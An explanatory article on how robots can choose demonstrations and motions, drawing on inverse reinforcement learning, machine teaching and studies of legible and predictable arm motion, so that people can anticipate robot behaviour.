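# How a robot can choose demonstrations that help people predict what it will do

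## What a person needs to know to predict a robot

People who ride in robots, work next to them or supervise them have to predict what the robots will do, often in situations they have never seen a robot handle. One line of robotics research tries to improve those predictions by carefully choosing what the robot shows people beforehand. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) start with a typical case. A self-driving car has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn, but there is another vehicle in the next lane. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind the other vehicle. A passenger who knows that this car puts safety well ahead of speed will expect it to brake, because the other option was to accelerate and cut in front, but one who doesn't know this may be surprised and possibly frightened.

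The first passenger need not have seen this manoeuvre before, because she knows something more general about the car that also applies on roads she has never travelled. Researchers call her working idea of the car a mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a mental model as a person's internal representation of a system, which the person builds through interaction and uses to reason about the system and predict it. They also complain that the field uses the term loosely, and definitions do vary. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, include beliefs about a robot's goals, intentions, capabilities "and more", while the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) adds an understanding of where the system stops working.

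Research on choosing demonstrations mostly concerns only the person's idea of what the robot is trying to achieve and how it trades one aim against another. Researchers usually test that idea by anticipation, which means correctly predicting the robot's behaviour in a situation the person has not seen before. The learner is the person who watches the demonstrations and later makes the predictions.

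### Why anticipate a robot at all

Occupants of an automated car have less control over its motion and may be less able to anticipate it. *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* gives both as reasons why automated driving may make more people sick. Passengers also tend to notice less of what is around the vehicle than drivers do, and *Future Path Presentation to Passengers of an Autonomous Wheelchair Using Vibrotactile Feedback* links the resulting inability to predict the vehicle to anxiety and discomfort.

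People who share a task with a robot need to predict its actions so they can coordinate with it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistive arm holding a cup. If the person cannot tell whether the arm will hand over the cup or set it down, they may find out too late to coordinate with it. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) describes a delivery robot on a building site. Workers could plan around the robot better if they knew when it would drive through mud and when it would take a long detour.

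Anticipating what a robot will do helps people stay safely out of its way, since a person who misjudges it may stand too close or put a hand in the wrong place. However, Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a perfectly predictable robot can still hurt someone, and that a robot with soft, low-force contact can still be hard to anticipate.

A person also has to decide whether to rely on the robot. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to get this wrong. Users who trust a robot too little intervene unnecessarily and lose the benefit of what it can do. Users who trust it too much expect correct behaviour in situations it cannot handle, and may find out only when it is too late to recover. Someone who can take over the controls therefore needs to predict the robot's mistakes too.

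### The objective behind the behaviour

Most of the methods assume that the robot is maximising a score, called its objective or reward function. A feature is a measurable aspect of the robot's behaviour, such as closeness to other cars, and the feature's weight determines how much it counts towards the score. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote the objective for driving as a weighted sum of features. Drivers trade off factors such as a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the right weights.

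In the notation of Huang and colleagues in 2017, the reward at each moment is

R = θ · φ(s, a, s′; E)

Here φ is the list of feature values and θ the list of weights. The dot means that one multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The features depend on the current state s, the action a, the next state s′ and the environment E, which is the particular situation the robot faces: the lanes, where the other cars are and how they move, where the robot starts. The path of states and actions that the robot follows in one environment is a trajectory, written ξ. To score a whole trajectory, one adds up the features over time,

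φ(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; E)

and takes θ · φ(ξ). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (at γ = 1 all moments count equally). The robot then follows the trajectory with the highest score available in that environment. A trajectory that a person watches in order to learn about the robot is a demonstration.

The robot could instead be described by its policy, the rule that gives its action in every state. A passenger who knew the complete policy could predict everything the robot would do, but that is an enormous amount to learn, and remembering a few pieces of it doesn't help much on a new road. Abbeel and Ng made this argument about machines that copy human drivers. Replaying an expert's trajectory fails because the traffic is different each time. They cited their field's founding assumption that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust,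 and transferable definition of the task". The same reward weights apply on every road, so a learner who gets them roughly right can work out how the robot will act on a new one.

For most purposes, a person needs only a roughly right idea of a robot's trade-offs. Huang and colleagues want users to have an implicit, qualitative feel for them, and do not expect anyone to write down an equation or assign a number to a manoeuvre. Everyday words for driving style already convey some of this. In *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe an aggressive automated car as one that drives faster, follows more closely, and accelerates and brakes more sharply, and a defensive one as one that keeps larger margins and moves more smoothly. But these words are not always enough to predict what a car will do. The car in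 the opening example is defensive but brakes hard, because in that spot it could not have both a wide margin and a smooth ride. A passenger who thinks of the car only as "gentle" will not expect this. She would need to know that the car gives more weight to distance from other cars than to smoothness.

The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the robot's behaviour matches its objective. This is reasonable for a car that plans by maximising an explicit score, but less so for a neural network whose training may have left it with habits that score badly. The second is that the learner already knows which features matter. Huang and colleagues note that a feature can be as complicated as one likes, so writing the objective as a weighted sum of features doesn't rule out any objective. But the learner still has to know what the features are before she can work out their weights, and a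 passenger who doesn't know that the car penalises turning the wheel won't work out how heavily it does so.

### A merging car, in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a car chooses the action with the highest reward, and its reward is −*a* × closeness − delay, so the weights θ are −*a* and −1. The car has to merge into a lane where another vehicle is driving, and it has two options.

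| Manoeuvre | Closeness | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 3 | 0 | 3*a* |
| Merge behind | 1 | 2 | *a* + 2 |

The car merges ahead when 3*a* < *a* + 2, that is, when *a* is below 1. At exactly 1, the two options tie. A learner who sees the car merge ahead can therefore rule out every value of *a* above 1. If it drops behind instead, she can rule out every value below 1.

When the same car is on an empty road, closeness and delay are both 0 whatever the value of *a*, so a reckless car and a timid one change lanes in exactly the same way. The learner can't rule out any value of *a* from these lane changes, however many they watch.

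A second demonstration in different traffic can narrow the range of *a* further. If the gap ahead is tighter, so that merging ahead has closeness 5, and everything else is unchanged, the car merges ahead only if 5*a* < *a* + 2, which requires *a* below 0.5. The learner cannot predict this choice from the first demonstration alone, because she knows only that *a* is below 1. If she sees the car drop behind, she learns that *a* is above 0.5, so it must be between 0.5 and 1. That is enough to predict what the car will do in some traffic she has never seen. For example, with a roomier gap, where merging ahead has closeness 2, the car merges ahead if *a* is below 2, so she can be sure it will do so.

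### Inferring objectives, in both directions

What the learner did with *a* is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, deriving behaviour from a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions are consistent with a given policy and gave the first algorithms for choosing among them.

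Engineers wanted IRL so that robots could learn from people. Adjusting weights by hand until a robot behaves as intended is tedious, and Abbeel and Ng observed that people teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating rather than by stating a reward function. A robot with an IRL algorithm can watch an expert drive, estimate weights that would explain the driving, and use them to plan its own. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites IRL's success in predicting trajectories and in guiding self-driving vehicles through unfamiliar environments.

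Behaviour never fully reveals the objective behind it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a reward function that gives everything the same score makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the expert did. The more relevant problem is that one stretch of behaviour can be optimal under two quite different objectives, so studying it can't show which one produced it. Some of this ambiguity is harmless to a learner who only wants to predict. In the merging example, doubling the weights on both closeness and delay changes no decision on any road, which is why the example could fix the weight on delay at 1. But confusing *a* = 0.6 with *a* = 0.9 can lead to wrong predictions, because the first car would merge into some gaps that the second would not.

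A demonstration therefore lets the learner set limits on the weights. Lee and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that moves on a grid and gets a penalty of 1 for every action. It takes a detour of two extra actions around some mud, so the penalty for entering the mud must be at least 2. It takes ten actions in all, so the delivery must be worth at least 10. The robot's actual weights were 3 for the mud and 26 for the delivery, but many other values of both would also fit this demonstration.

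In research on predicting robots, the robot knows its weights and the person has to infer them. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes both this problem and the reverse. A robot that works with people has to estimate what they want from what they do, while the people try to do the same with the robot.

People probably reason in roughly this way. Lee and colleagues give the example of a manager whose new employee arrives on time every day. The manager concludes that the employee values punctuality and expects a prompt arrival at other work events, including ones that have never come up. The manager first infers what the employee cares about, then works out what someone who cares about it would do in a new setting. A passenger predicting a car has to do both. Even with a good sense of the car's weights, she could fail to anticipate what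 it will do if she misjudges how tight a gap is or overlooks a manoeuvre the car could make. People also make these inferences inexactly, so a robot that relies on them needs some model of how people make them.

### Choosing what to show

People do get better at predicting a robot just by watching it, but Huang and colleagues warn that this familiarisation "may be lengthy", because a robot's everyday behaviour can reveal little about its priorities. On an empty highway, for example, a car stays in its lane at the speed limit however it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars. A passenger who sees mostly this might ride for weeks and feel that she knows the car, yet learn almost nothing about how it merges in heavy traffic.

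Machine teaching, also called algorithmic teaching, is the study of how a teacher who already knows the target can pick the examples from which a particular learner will best learn it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the gain over random examples can be, using a problem much like the merging car. A learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example is a number labelled as below the threshold or not. With randomly drawn examples, the learner needs about 1,000 to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If the learner can choose which numbers to ask about, halving the remaining interval each time, it needs around 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, one just below it and one just above.

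For the merging car, the unknown *a* plays the part of the threshold, and each traffic situation asks whether *a* lies above or below some value. If *a* is really 0.8, the best lesson is a pair of merges: one in which any car with *a* below 0.81 would go ahead, and one in which only a car with *a* below 0.79 would. The learner sees the car go ahead in the first and drop behind in the second. Random traffic would produce such a pair only by luck. Nor does the car have to put on an act. It drives in both cases exactly as it always would, and the teaching lies entirely in the choice of situations. (A robot can also alter its motion to make a point, as with legible motion, from which an observer can quickly infer the goal, in contrast to predictable motion, which matches what someone who knows the goal expects.)

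Displaying the robot's five weights on a dashboard would not help most passengers much. Zhu and colleagues explain why a robot should give demonstrations instead by comparing it to a geologist who wants students to tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart. She knows the right boundaries between the types but can't transfer them directly into her students' heads, and writing them out as formulas would be little help to most people, so she teaches with rock samples she has chosen.

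In general form, the teacher looks for the set of examples D that minimises

TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = Learn(D)

The risk measures how far the learner's conclusion θ̂ is from what the teacher wanted, and η sets how much weight the teacher gives to the cost of a long or tiring lesson. The cost can be the number of examples, or it can give more weight to examples that are harder for a human student to absorb. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) poses this problem for objectives, where the teacher must find the smallest number of demonstrations from which an IRL learner can recover the demonstrator's reward function, up to differences that don't matter.

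Learn, the learner's own method, is the difficult term because a robot teaching a passenger has to guess it, whereas a teacher whose student is a computer program can look it up. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the method's importance with a student who must learn the slope of a line through the origin. If the student fits the line by ordinary least squares, a single point on the line is enough. If the student's method also pulls every estimate towards zero, the same point teaches the wrong slope, and the teacher would have to place the point off the line to compensate.

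## Legible motion, predictable motion and learning by watching (2013–2014)

Much of the early research on what people infer from a robot's movements concerned an arm reaching for one of two objects on a table. A person helping the robot clear the table wants to know early which object it will take, so she can reach for the other. If she already knows which one it will take, she wants to know what path the arm will follow, so she can keep her hands clear. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa showed that moving as people expect can conflict with making intentions clear. Roboticists had tended to assume that a robot that did the first also did the second.

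Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, combined that result with a method for planning the motion. They call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer work out the goal from the movement quickly and confidently. Similarly, someone's usual hurried handwriting is predictable to friends who open her diary, but she writes more legibly when somebody else has to read it.

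The conflict appears when the objects are close together. For the first half of its path, an arm reaching straight for the right-hand bottle looks much like an arm reaching straight for the left-hand one. The arm can make its target obvious by swinging out to the right, but someone who already knew the target would not expect the swing.

### A model of the observer

A robot that wants to plan either kind of motion needs a guess at how observers reason. Dragan and Srinivasa took theirs from psychology, where Csibra and Gergely had argued that people expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently (the "principle of rational action"). They expressed efficiency as a cost function C, which assigns a number to every trajectory ξ, with lower numbers for more efficient ones. The trajectory an observer most expects is the cheapest one that ends at the goal G. She would hardly be astonished by a slightly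 different one, though, so other trajectories remain possible and become exponentially less probable as their cost rises:

P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C[ξ])

Now suppose that she doesn't know the goal and has watched the arm move from its start S to a point Q. By Bayes' rule, and with an approximation that replaces all the ways the arm might continue with the cheapest one, the probability she gives to each goal is

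P(G | ξ_S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here V_G(Q) is the least effort needed to get from Q to G, and P(G) is how likely she thought that goal was beforehand. The formula adds V_G(Q) to the effort the arm has already used, then subtracts the least effort needed for the whole trip to G. The result is the effort the arm would have wasted if G were its goal. A goal is more probable when it implies less wasted effort.

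A trajectory's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal G* over the course of the motion,

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where the weight f(t) is larger early on. One choice is the time remaining, f(t) = T − t, for a motion of duration T.

The observer in this model knows the robot's cost function and has to infer its goal, whereas the passenger in the merging car knows where the car is going and has to infer the weights in its cost function.

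### A two-goal reach in numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one bottle at (−1, 2) and another at (1, 2). Its goal is the bottle on the right, and the reach takes one unit of time. The cost is half the squared speed, added up over time, C[ξ] = ½∫|ξ′(t)|² dt, which Dragan and Srinivasa also used in their examples. The lowest-cost way to cover a distance d in time T is a straight line at constant speed, with a cost of d²/(2T). The squared distance to either bottle is 1² + 2² = 5, so the straight reach has a cost of 2.5.

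A path that bulges to the right (x = 3t − 2t², y = 2t) passes through (1, 1) halfway, directly in front of the right-hand bottle. Its cost is 3.17, about 27% more than the straight path's. An observer who knows the goal would consider it about half as probable as the straight path, since e^(−0.67) is 0.51.

An observer who doesn't know the goal learns more from the curved path. Halfway along the straight path, the hand is at (0.5, 1). Its squared distances to the bottles are 1.25 on the right and 3.25 on the left, and with half a unit of time left, these are also the remaining costs. Everything else in the formula is the same for both bottles, so the odds in favour of the right-hand one are e^(3.25 − 1.25), or about 7 to 1. Halfway along the curved path, the squared distances are 1 and 5, so the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

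| Share of the reach completed | Probability of the true goal, straight path | Probability of the true goal, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| One half | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Three quarters | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

With weights of 1, ¾, ½ and ¼ on these four moments, the legibility score is 0.67 for the straight path and 0.75 for the curved one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first half of the reach, because any path to the bottle makes the goal clear by the end.

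Dragan and Srinivasa's planner finds such paths by starting from the most efficient one and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the score. The optimisation produced exaggeration, a standard device of animators, without anyone programming it in.

With two goals, however, the optimisation can keep increasing legibility by exaggerating the path further. A path that swung out as far as (3, 1) at the halfway point would have a cost of 19.2, nearly eight times that of the straight path, and the formula would by then give the true goal a probability above 0.9999. A real person watching would probably wonder whether the robot had broken down, but the formula can't represent that possibility because it only compares the listed goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the cost, C[ξ] ≤ β, and called the permitted range a trust region, since the model of the observer can be trusted only while the motion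 is not too strange. How large β can be depends on how people interpret exaggerated motion.

### Testing the two properties on people

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the distinction. Each video showed a dot on a screen, a human arm or HERB, a two-armed robot on a mobile base, reaching towards one of two objects close together. For each of the three, the researchers had prepared one trajectory with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score. Some participants knew the goal and drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Others, who did not know the goal, stopped the video as soon as they thought they could name it.

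People guessing the goal did better with the legible trajectories. They averaged 6.75, against 5.73 for the predictable ones, on a scale that gave nothing for a wrong answer and more for an earlier correct one. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5. People who knew the goal found the predictable trajectories closer to what they had expected, by 0.8 points on average. Both effects were small, and the difference in expectedness came from the dot and the human arm. (The p-value printed for the human arm, 0.28, doesn't fit the researchers' statement that the effect held there, and may be a misprint.) With HERB, people found the legible trajectory at least as expected as the predictable one.

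To find out why, the researchers asked five local people without technical backgrounds how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle. Each imagined a different motion. One thought the hand would come in from the side because it was so big that it might otherwise knock over the other object. Another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, because it didn't look flexible enough to reach straight ahead. A third thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and a fourth thought it would push against the other object for support. The planner used one cost function to model everybody's expectations, but these five people each seem to have had a different one in mind.

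To find the limit of useful exaggeration, Dragan and Srinivasa showed the moving dot to another 297 people, using seven settings of the trust region, from the straight path up to β = 320. Every setting of 20 or more made the goal easier to guess than the straight path did, and the score peaked at 40. The researchers had expected the score to fall after that, but it did not do so significantly. With the largest trust region, however, people mostly either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the end, as if the middle of the motion was little help.

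The researchers showed 90 more people only the first half of the motion and asked them to name the goal and rate their confidence. People were more often right, and more confident, at β = 40 than with either the straight path or β = 320. At β = 320, they were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. The value of 40 is specific to that scene and cost function. A robot in a kitchen would have to find its own limit, probably a higher one where objects stand close together and a straight reach is more ambiguous.

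### Working beside the arm

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with HERB, rather than watch a video and name the robot's goal. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person collected the ingredients for that colour from matching bins. The sooner the person could tell which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start. Each participant did the task with legible motion, with predictable motion and with what the researchers called functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without collisions.

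The researchers used the third order as their test because its cups stood close together and far from the robot. Participants identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with it. Legible motion gave no advantage in the first order, where the cups stood well apart. Functional motion was by far the worst, although its planner samples paths at random and the researchers deliberately picked the least legible of a small set. Several participants read intentions into the resulting detours, and one wrote that the robot "tricked me".

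Recognising the cup sooner did not clearly shorten the whole task. Fifteen of the 18 participants finished faster with legible motion, but the average difference from predictable motion was not significant. In the video recordings, some participants guessed correctly but then hesitated and looked back at the arm to make sure. Twelve of the 18 still preferred legible motion to the alternatives.

Asking people how predictable a motion was can mislead, because participants in the middle of a joint task seem to have reported how well the work was going rather than what they had foreseen. Those who found the legible motion easy to work with also tended to rate it as what they would have expected, and some called it "direct" or "efficient", which it wasn't. Ratings of legibility and predictability correlated at 0.91. Dragan and colleagues also showed both motions online to 16 other people, who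 did not have to make tea or guess a cup. In about 70% of their choices, they picked the predictable motion as the better match to what they expected.

### Straight paths and crowded tables

Exaggeration has done less well in some other experiments. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people in front of a real Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, with 15 coloured cups in a row on the table, ten of which were possible targets. As the arm moved, each person turned a pointer towards the cup they thought it was going for, and the researchers recorded when the pointer settled on the right one. The arm used five kinds of path, all lasting eight seconds. People identified the target soonest when the robot's hand pointed at it and travelled in a straight line. They were next quickest when the hand pointed at the target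 but followed an exaggerated curve, and they generally did worst with the path that moved the robot's joints least.

Straight pointing paths had shorter average times than curved pointing paths throughout this experiment, but the pairwise tests that Zhao and colleagues report list no significant difference between the two. *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) therefore overstates the result when it cites the experiment as showing that straight motion expresses intent better than curved motion. The safer conclusion is that curving the path gave no benefit on that table. The orientation of the hand probably mattered more, since people took longer to read a hand that travelled along the same straight line while pointing down at the table.

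Zhao and colleagues blame the number of cups. With two bottles, a swing to the right shows that the hand is heading for the right-hand one, but in a row of ten cups it sends the hand towards those to the right of the target. This is consistent with the model. Dragan and Srinivasa had already pointed out that the most legible path to the middle one of several objects is straight, because any exaggeration would suggest a different goal. The Baxter experiment used their idea of an exaggerated curve but did not use their optimiser to calculate the curve for ten cups.

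Kebüde and colleagues asked 14 people to reach for a bottle and make their target as clear as they could through movement alone. Hardly anyone exaggerated the path. People slowed down (from 650 to 750 milliseconds on average), opened their hands earlier in the reach, and often changed how they grasped the bottle. The researchers then built these cues into videos of a simulated arm and had 30 people guess its target. The score was the fraction of the video that had passed before a correct guess, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. It was 0.533 without any cues, 0.629 with an exaggerated path alone, and 0.444 with all the cues, including exaggeration. Crowding cannot explain why exaggeration alone made the score worse, because there were only two objects. Kebüde and colleagues suspect that the single camera angle was responsible, since a sideways swing is harder to interpret on a flat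 screen. Even so, a planner that can change only the hand's path leaves out the timing and grasp cues that people use.

Later planners have tried to take more of the surroundings into account. *Through the Clutter* describes a planner for crowded tables that was significantly more legible than the leading planner of the time in an in-person test with Baxter robots. What an observer needs to know also varies with the setting. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) considers people who meet a robot in a hallway, and compares motion that makes the robot's destination clear with motion that makes clear on which side it will pass. The researchers expected people to recognize the passing side faster and more accurately, which is plausible, since someone walking past a robot has little need to know its destination.

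Legible motion can also show people what a robot has inferred about their goals. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object she wants and helps her towards it. If the cup and the tissues lie in roughly the same direction, she cannot tell from an efficient movement whether the robot has inferred the right one, so she keeps steering. The robot in the study scores each possible action by how much more likely it would be under the inferred goal than under the most easily confused alternative, and balances that score against progress towards the goal. The researchers tested this method with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm. Users understood which goal the robot had inferred significantly better than with ordinary assistance, and they put less effort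 into steering.

Liu and colleagues plan the arm's movements explicitly. Other researchers now produce legible motion with diffusion models, neural networks that learn from recorded movements and generate new ones by removing noise step by step. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, exaggerate the motion only when another object lies where the observer could confuse it with the target. They judge the results by computed measures such as the hand's distance from the wrong object. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the amount of legibility adjustable and leaves tests with people to future work. Given the results with HERB and with Kebüde's simulated arm, a good computed score is weak evidence that people will read the motion correctly.

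### Learning the robot's motion by watching it

Every planner of this kind depends on a guess about what people expect, and people's expectations of HERB differed. The robot could try to learn them from demonstrations, but inexperienced users find it hard to demonstrate good motion for an arm with many joints, and the learning algorithms also struggle with such arms. *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) instead kept the robot's cost function fixed and studied whether people could get used to the robot's motion by watching it.

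The researchers made the task as easy to learn as they could. HERB always reached with its right arm for a bottle on a table, and the bottle could stand at any of 15 points on a 15-centimetre grid. HERB's planner kept the path short and away from obstacles. The researchers asked 25 people, recruited online, to try to learn how the robot moves by watching it reach for the bottle at 13 of these points, in order from simple to complex.

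Before and after the training, the participants took the same test of six situations. In each, they saw HERB in its starting position and wrote down how they imagined it would move. Then they watched three videos and chose the one that matched their expectation, or none of them. One video showed HERB's actual motion. The other two differed from it, and from each other, by at least 20 centimetres at the hand or the elbow, enough to matter to somebody standing nearby. Two of the six situations came from the training set, two used a bottle position from the training set with a different starting pose or an added obstacle, and two used the grid positions that the researchers had held back.

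Accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, or about one more correct answer in six for each person. Picking a video at random would give 33%. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion natural when people can predict it without training, and by that standard HERB's motion was already moderately natural. After training, accuracy was only 84% even on situations the participants had just watched, and it did not improve at all on the two held-back positions, which lay at the limits of the task. Participants did not seem to notice this, rating their confidence in predicting HERB in a new situation at an average of 5.76 out of 7.

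The evidence that training failed on the held-back positions comes from two questions per person, and the statistical analysis did not confirm that training helped less there than elsewhere. The overall gain could also be somewhat overstated. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that taking the first test may have alerted people to what to look for, and no comparison group took the test twice without watching the examples in between. However, nobody learned the right answers between the two tests.

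### When the motion is unnatural

The researchers then repeated the study with a cost function that penalized wrist movement heavily and shoulder movement lightly, so HERB swung its shoulder where a person would mostly turn the wrist. Every motion was still the best one under a fixed rule, so a learner who understood the rule could in principle have predicted all of them.

The 24 people in this study answered 34% of the questions correctly before the training, about what guessing would give, and 48% after seeing thirteen examples. Where possible, the researchers had included the more natural motion among the wrong answers. On those questions, the share who chose HERB's true motion rose from 29% to 43%, but 48% still chose the natural one, so the training had only partly changed what people expected.

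More examples of the same kind did not help. Dragan and Srinivasa filled in the grid and trained further groups of 25 people on 21 or 29 examples. Accuracy after 21 examples was no better than after 13, and after 29 it was lower, especially on situations that had appeared in the training. They guess that people given more examples stopped remembering particular cases and relied on a less accurate general rule, but they say the drop may also be due to chance.

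A person's prior idea of how an arm should move therefore limits what she learns from watching one. Part of the burden also falls on the robot's designers, who can leave people a good deal less to learn by choosing motion that is close to natural.

### Standing too close

Dragan and Srinivasa also tested whether people who could predict the robot better would be more comfortable next to it. In the laboratory, they asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while still confident that its arm would not hit them during its reach. They measured the distance using marks on the floor every five inches. The participants then went through the training, half with the natural motion and half with the less natural one, and chose a spot again.

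Before seeing HERB move, participants stood about 33 inches from the arm on average, even though it could have touched someone 45 inches away. After the training, they stood about 7 inches closer. Half of them were then too close to be safe for that particular reach: five of the eight who had seen natural motion and three of the eight who had seen less natural motion.

The participants stood about 26 inches away on average, close to the safe distance of 25 inches for one motion and 27.5 for the other. But if the average person stands at the edge of the arm's path, many people will be inside it. The participants had learned roughly where the arm would go but left no margin for error. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer, because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much.

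The evidence for that is thin. The rise in the number of people standing too close was only marginally significant, and participants learned from videos but had to judge distances in a real room, which may explain some of their errors. Still, the experiment suggests that a person can become better at predicting a robot and yet put herself in more danger, if her confidence grows faster than her accuracy.

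### Examples that show a difference

Eight years later, Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, proposed a reason why watching had taught people so little. They drew on variation theory, an account of learning that education researchers have tested in classrooms on subjects from mathematics to vocabulary. According to the theory, people notice an aspect of something only when they see it vary. A teacher should begin with repetition, showing the same thing several times in the same setting. Next comes contrast, in which the aspect to be learned changes and everything else stays fixed. In generalisation, that aspect stays fixed and the rest changes. In the last step, fusion, everything varies together, as it does in ordinary life.

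The participants had to learn the rule by which HERB moves. The training kept that rule constant and varied the bottle's position, which is generalisation. During training, they never saw a different rule applied with the bottle in the same place, so they could watch the shoulder swing 13 times without knowing whether the swing came from the robot's way of moving or from the bottle's position. The contrast appeared only in the test, when they saw three different motions side by side and nobody told them which was right. Booth and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of teaching between people and robots, and none followed the full sequence.

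In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues tried adding contrast in a small preliminary study. They wrote three planners for a simpler arm. One produced natural motion, and the other two turned the joints one after another, one starting at the wrist and the other at the shoulder. People had to learn to recognise the wrist-first motion. In the test, they saw all three planners move the arm between the same two positions and tried to pick the wrist-first one.

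The 18 untrained people chose correctly 2.0% of the time, far below chance, because they picked the natural motion nine times out of ten. Another 19 people watched wrist-first reaches to 14 different targets, much as in the earlier study, and got 52.4% right. The remaining 21 saw only seven targets, but for each they watched the wrist-first and shoulder-first motions side by side, with the correct one marked. They got 70.2% right. The difference between the two trained groups was not quite significant overall (p = 0.08), but it was larger and significant in settings that had not appeared in the training (72.4% against 50.0%, p = 0.01).

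People learned more from contrasting examples, which covered half as many targets in the same number of videos. But the test favoured the contrast group because one of its wrong answers was the shoulder-first motion, which that group had already seen marked as wrong seven times. The other trained group first saw it in the test. Some of the advantage could therefore come from recognising a known wrong answer rather than from understanding how the arm moves. A test using wrong answers that neither group had seen before could separate the two explanations. Later researchers took up the idea of showing a robot's wrong behaviour alongside the right one to teach people its objective.

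## Teaching an objective to a person who infers imperfectly (2016–2017)

People trying to learn how HERB moves watched it reach for a bottle at one grid point after another, but nobody had calculated which reaches would teach them the most. That would have required a model that predicts what a learner will conclude from each demonstration. In 2016, Huang, Held and colleagues proposed in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions* to take such a model from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and adapt it to allow for people's inexact inferences. Huang and colleagues presented the full method in 2017, using it to choose demonstrations of a simulated self-driving car.

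### A learner who makes no mistakes

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, had already shown how to teach an objective to a computer program. Their learner assumes that the demonstrator always takes the best available action, so it discards every set of weights under which a different action would have been better. Zhu and colleagues call the remaining sets of weights the version space. Cakmak and Lopes measure the remaining uncertainty by drawing sets of weights at random from a bounded range and computing the fraction that the learner would not discard. The teacher keeps adding whichever demonstration reduces that fraction the most.

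In one of their tasks, a robot has to reach a star on a small map where dark squares use ten times as much battery as light ones. The algorithm chose a single demonstration, which starts where a short route over dark squares and a long route over light squares are closest to equally good, and the robot takes the long one. The learner can then tell that dark squares must use enough extra battery to justify a long detour. With random starting points, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on two of the four tasks, and about eight times as many on the other two.

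People seldom find such demonstrations without help. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to teach one of the tasks. Only five of the 40 who got no advice chose an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 who had read a hint to show the robot choosing between reasonable alternatives.

People can't match the program as learners either. A passenger doesn't have the exact coordinates of the car's path or of the vehicles around it, and she can't tell the best possible path for a set of weights from one that is very slightly worse. This matters a lot in driving, because almost any change in the weights shifts the car's path a little. When Huang and colleagues chose demonstrations for an exact learner, the algorithm stopped after one, because every other candidate set of weights would have produced an at least slightly different path in that environment. A passenger who watched the same demonstration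 would still consider many of those candidates possible.

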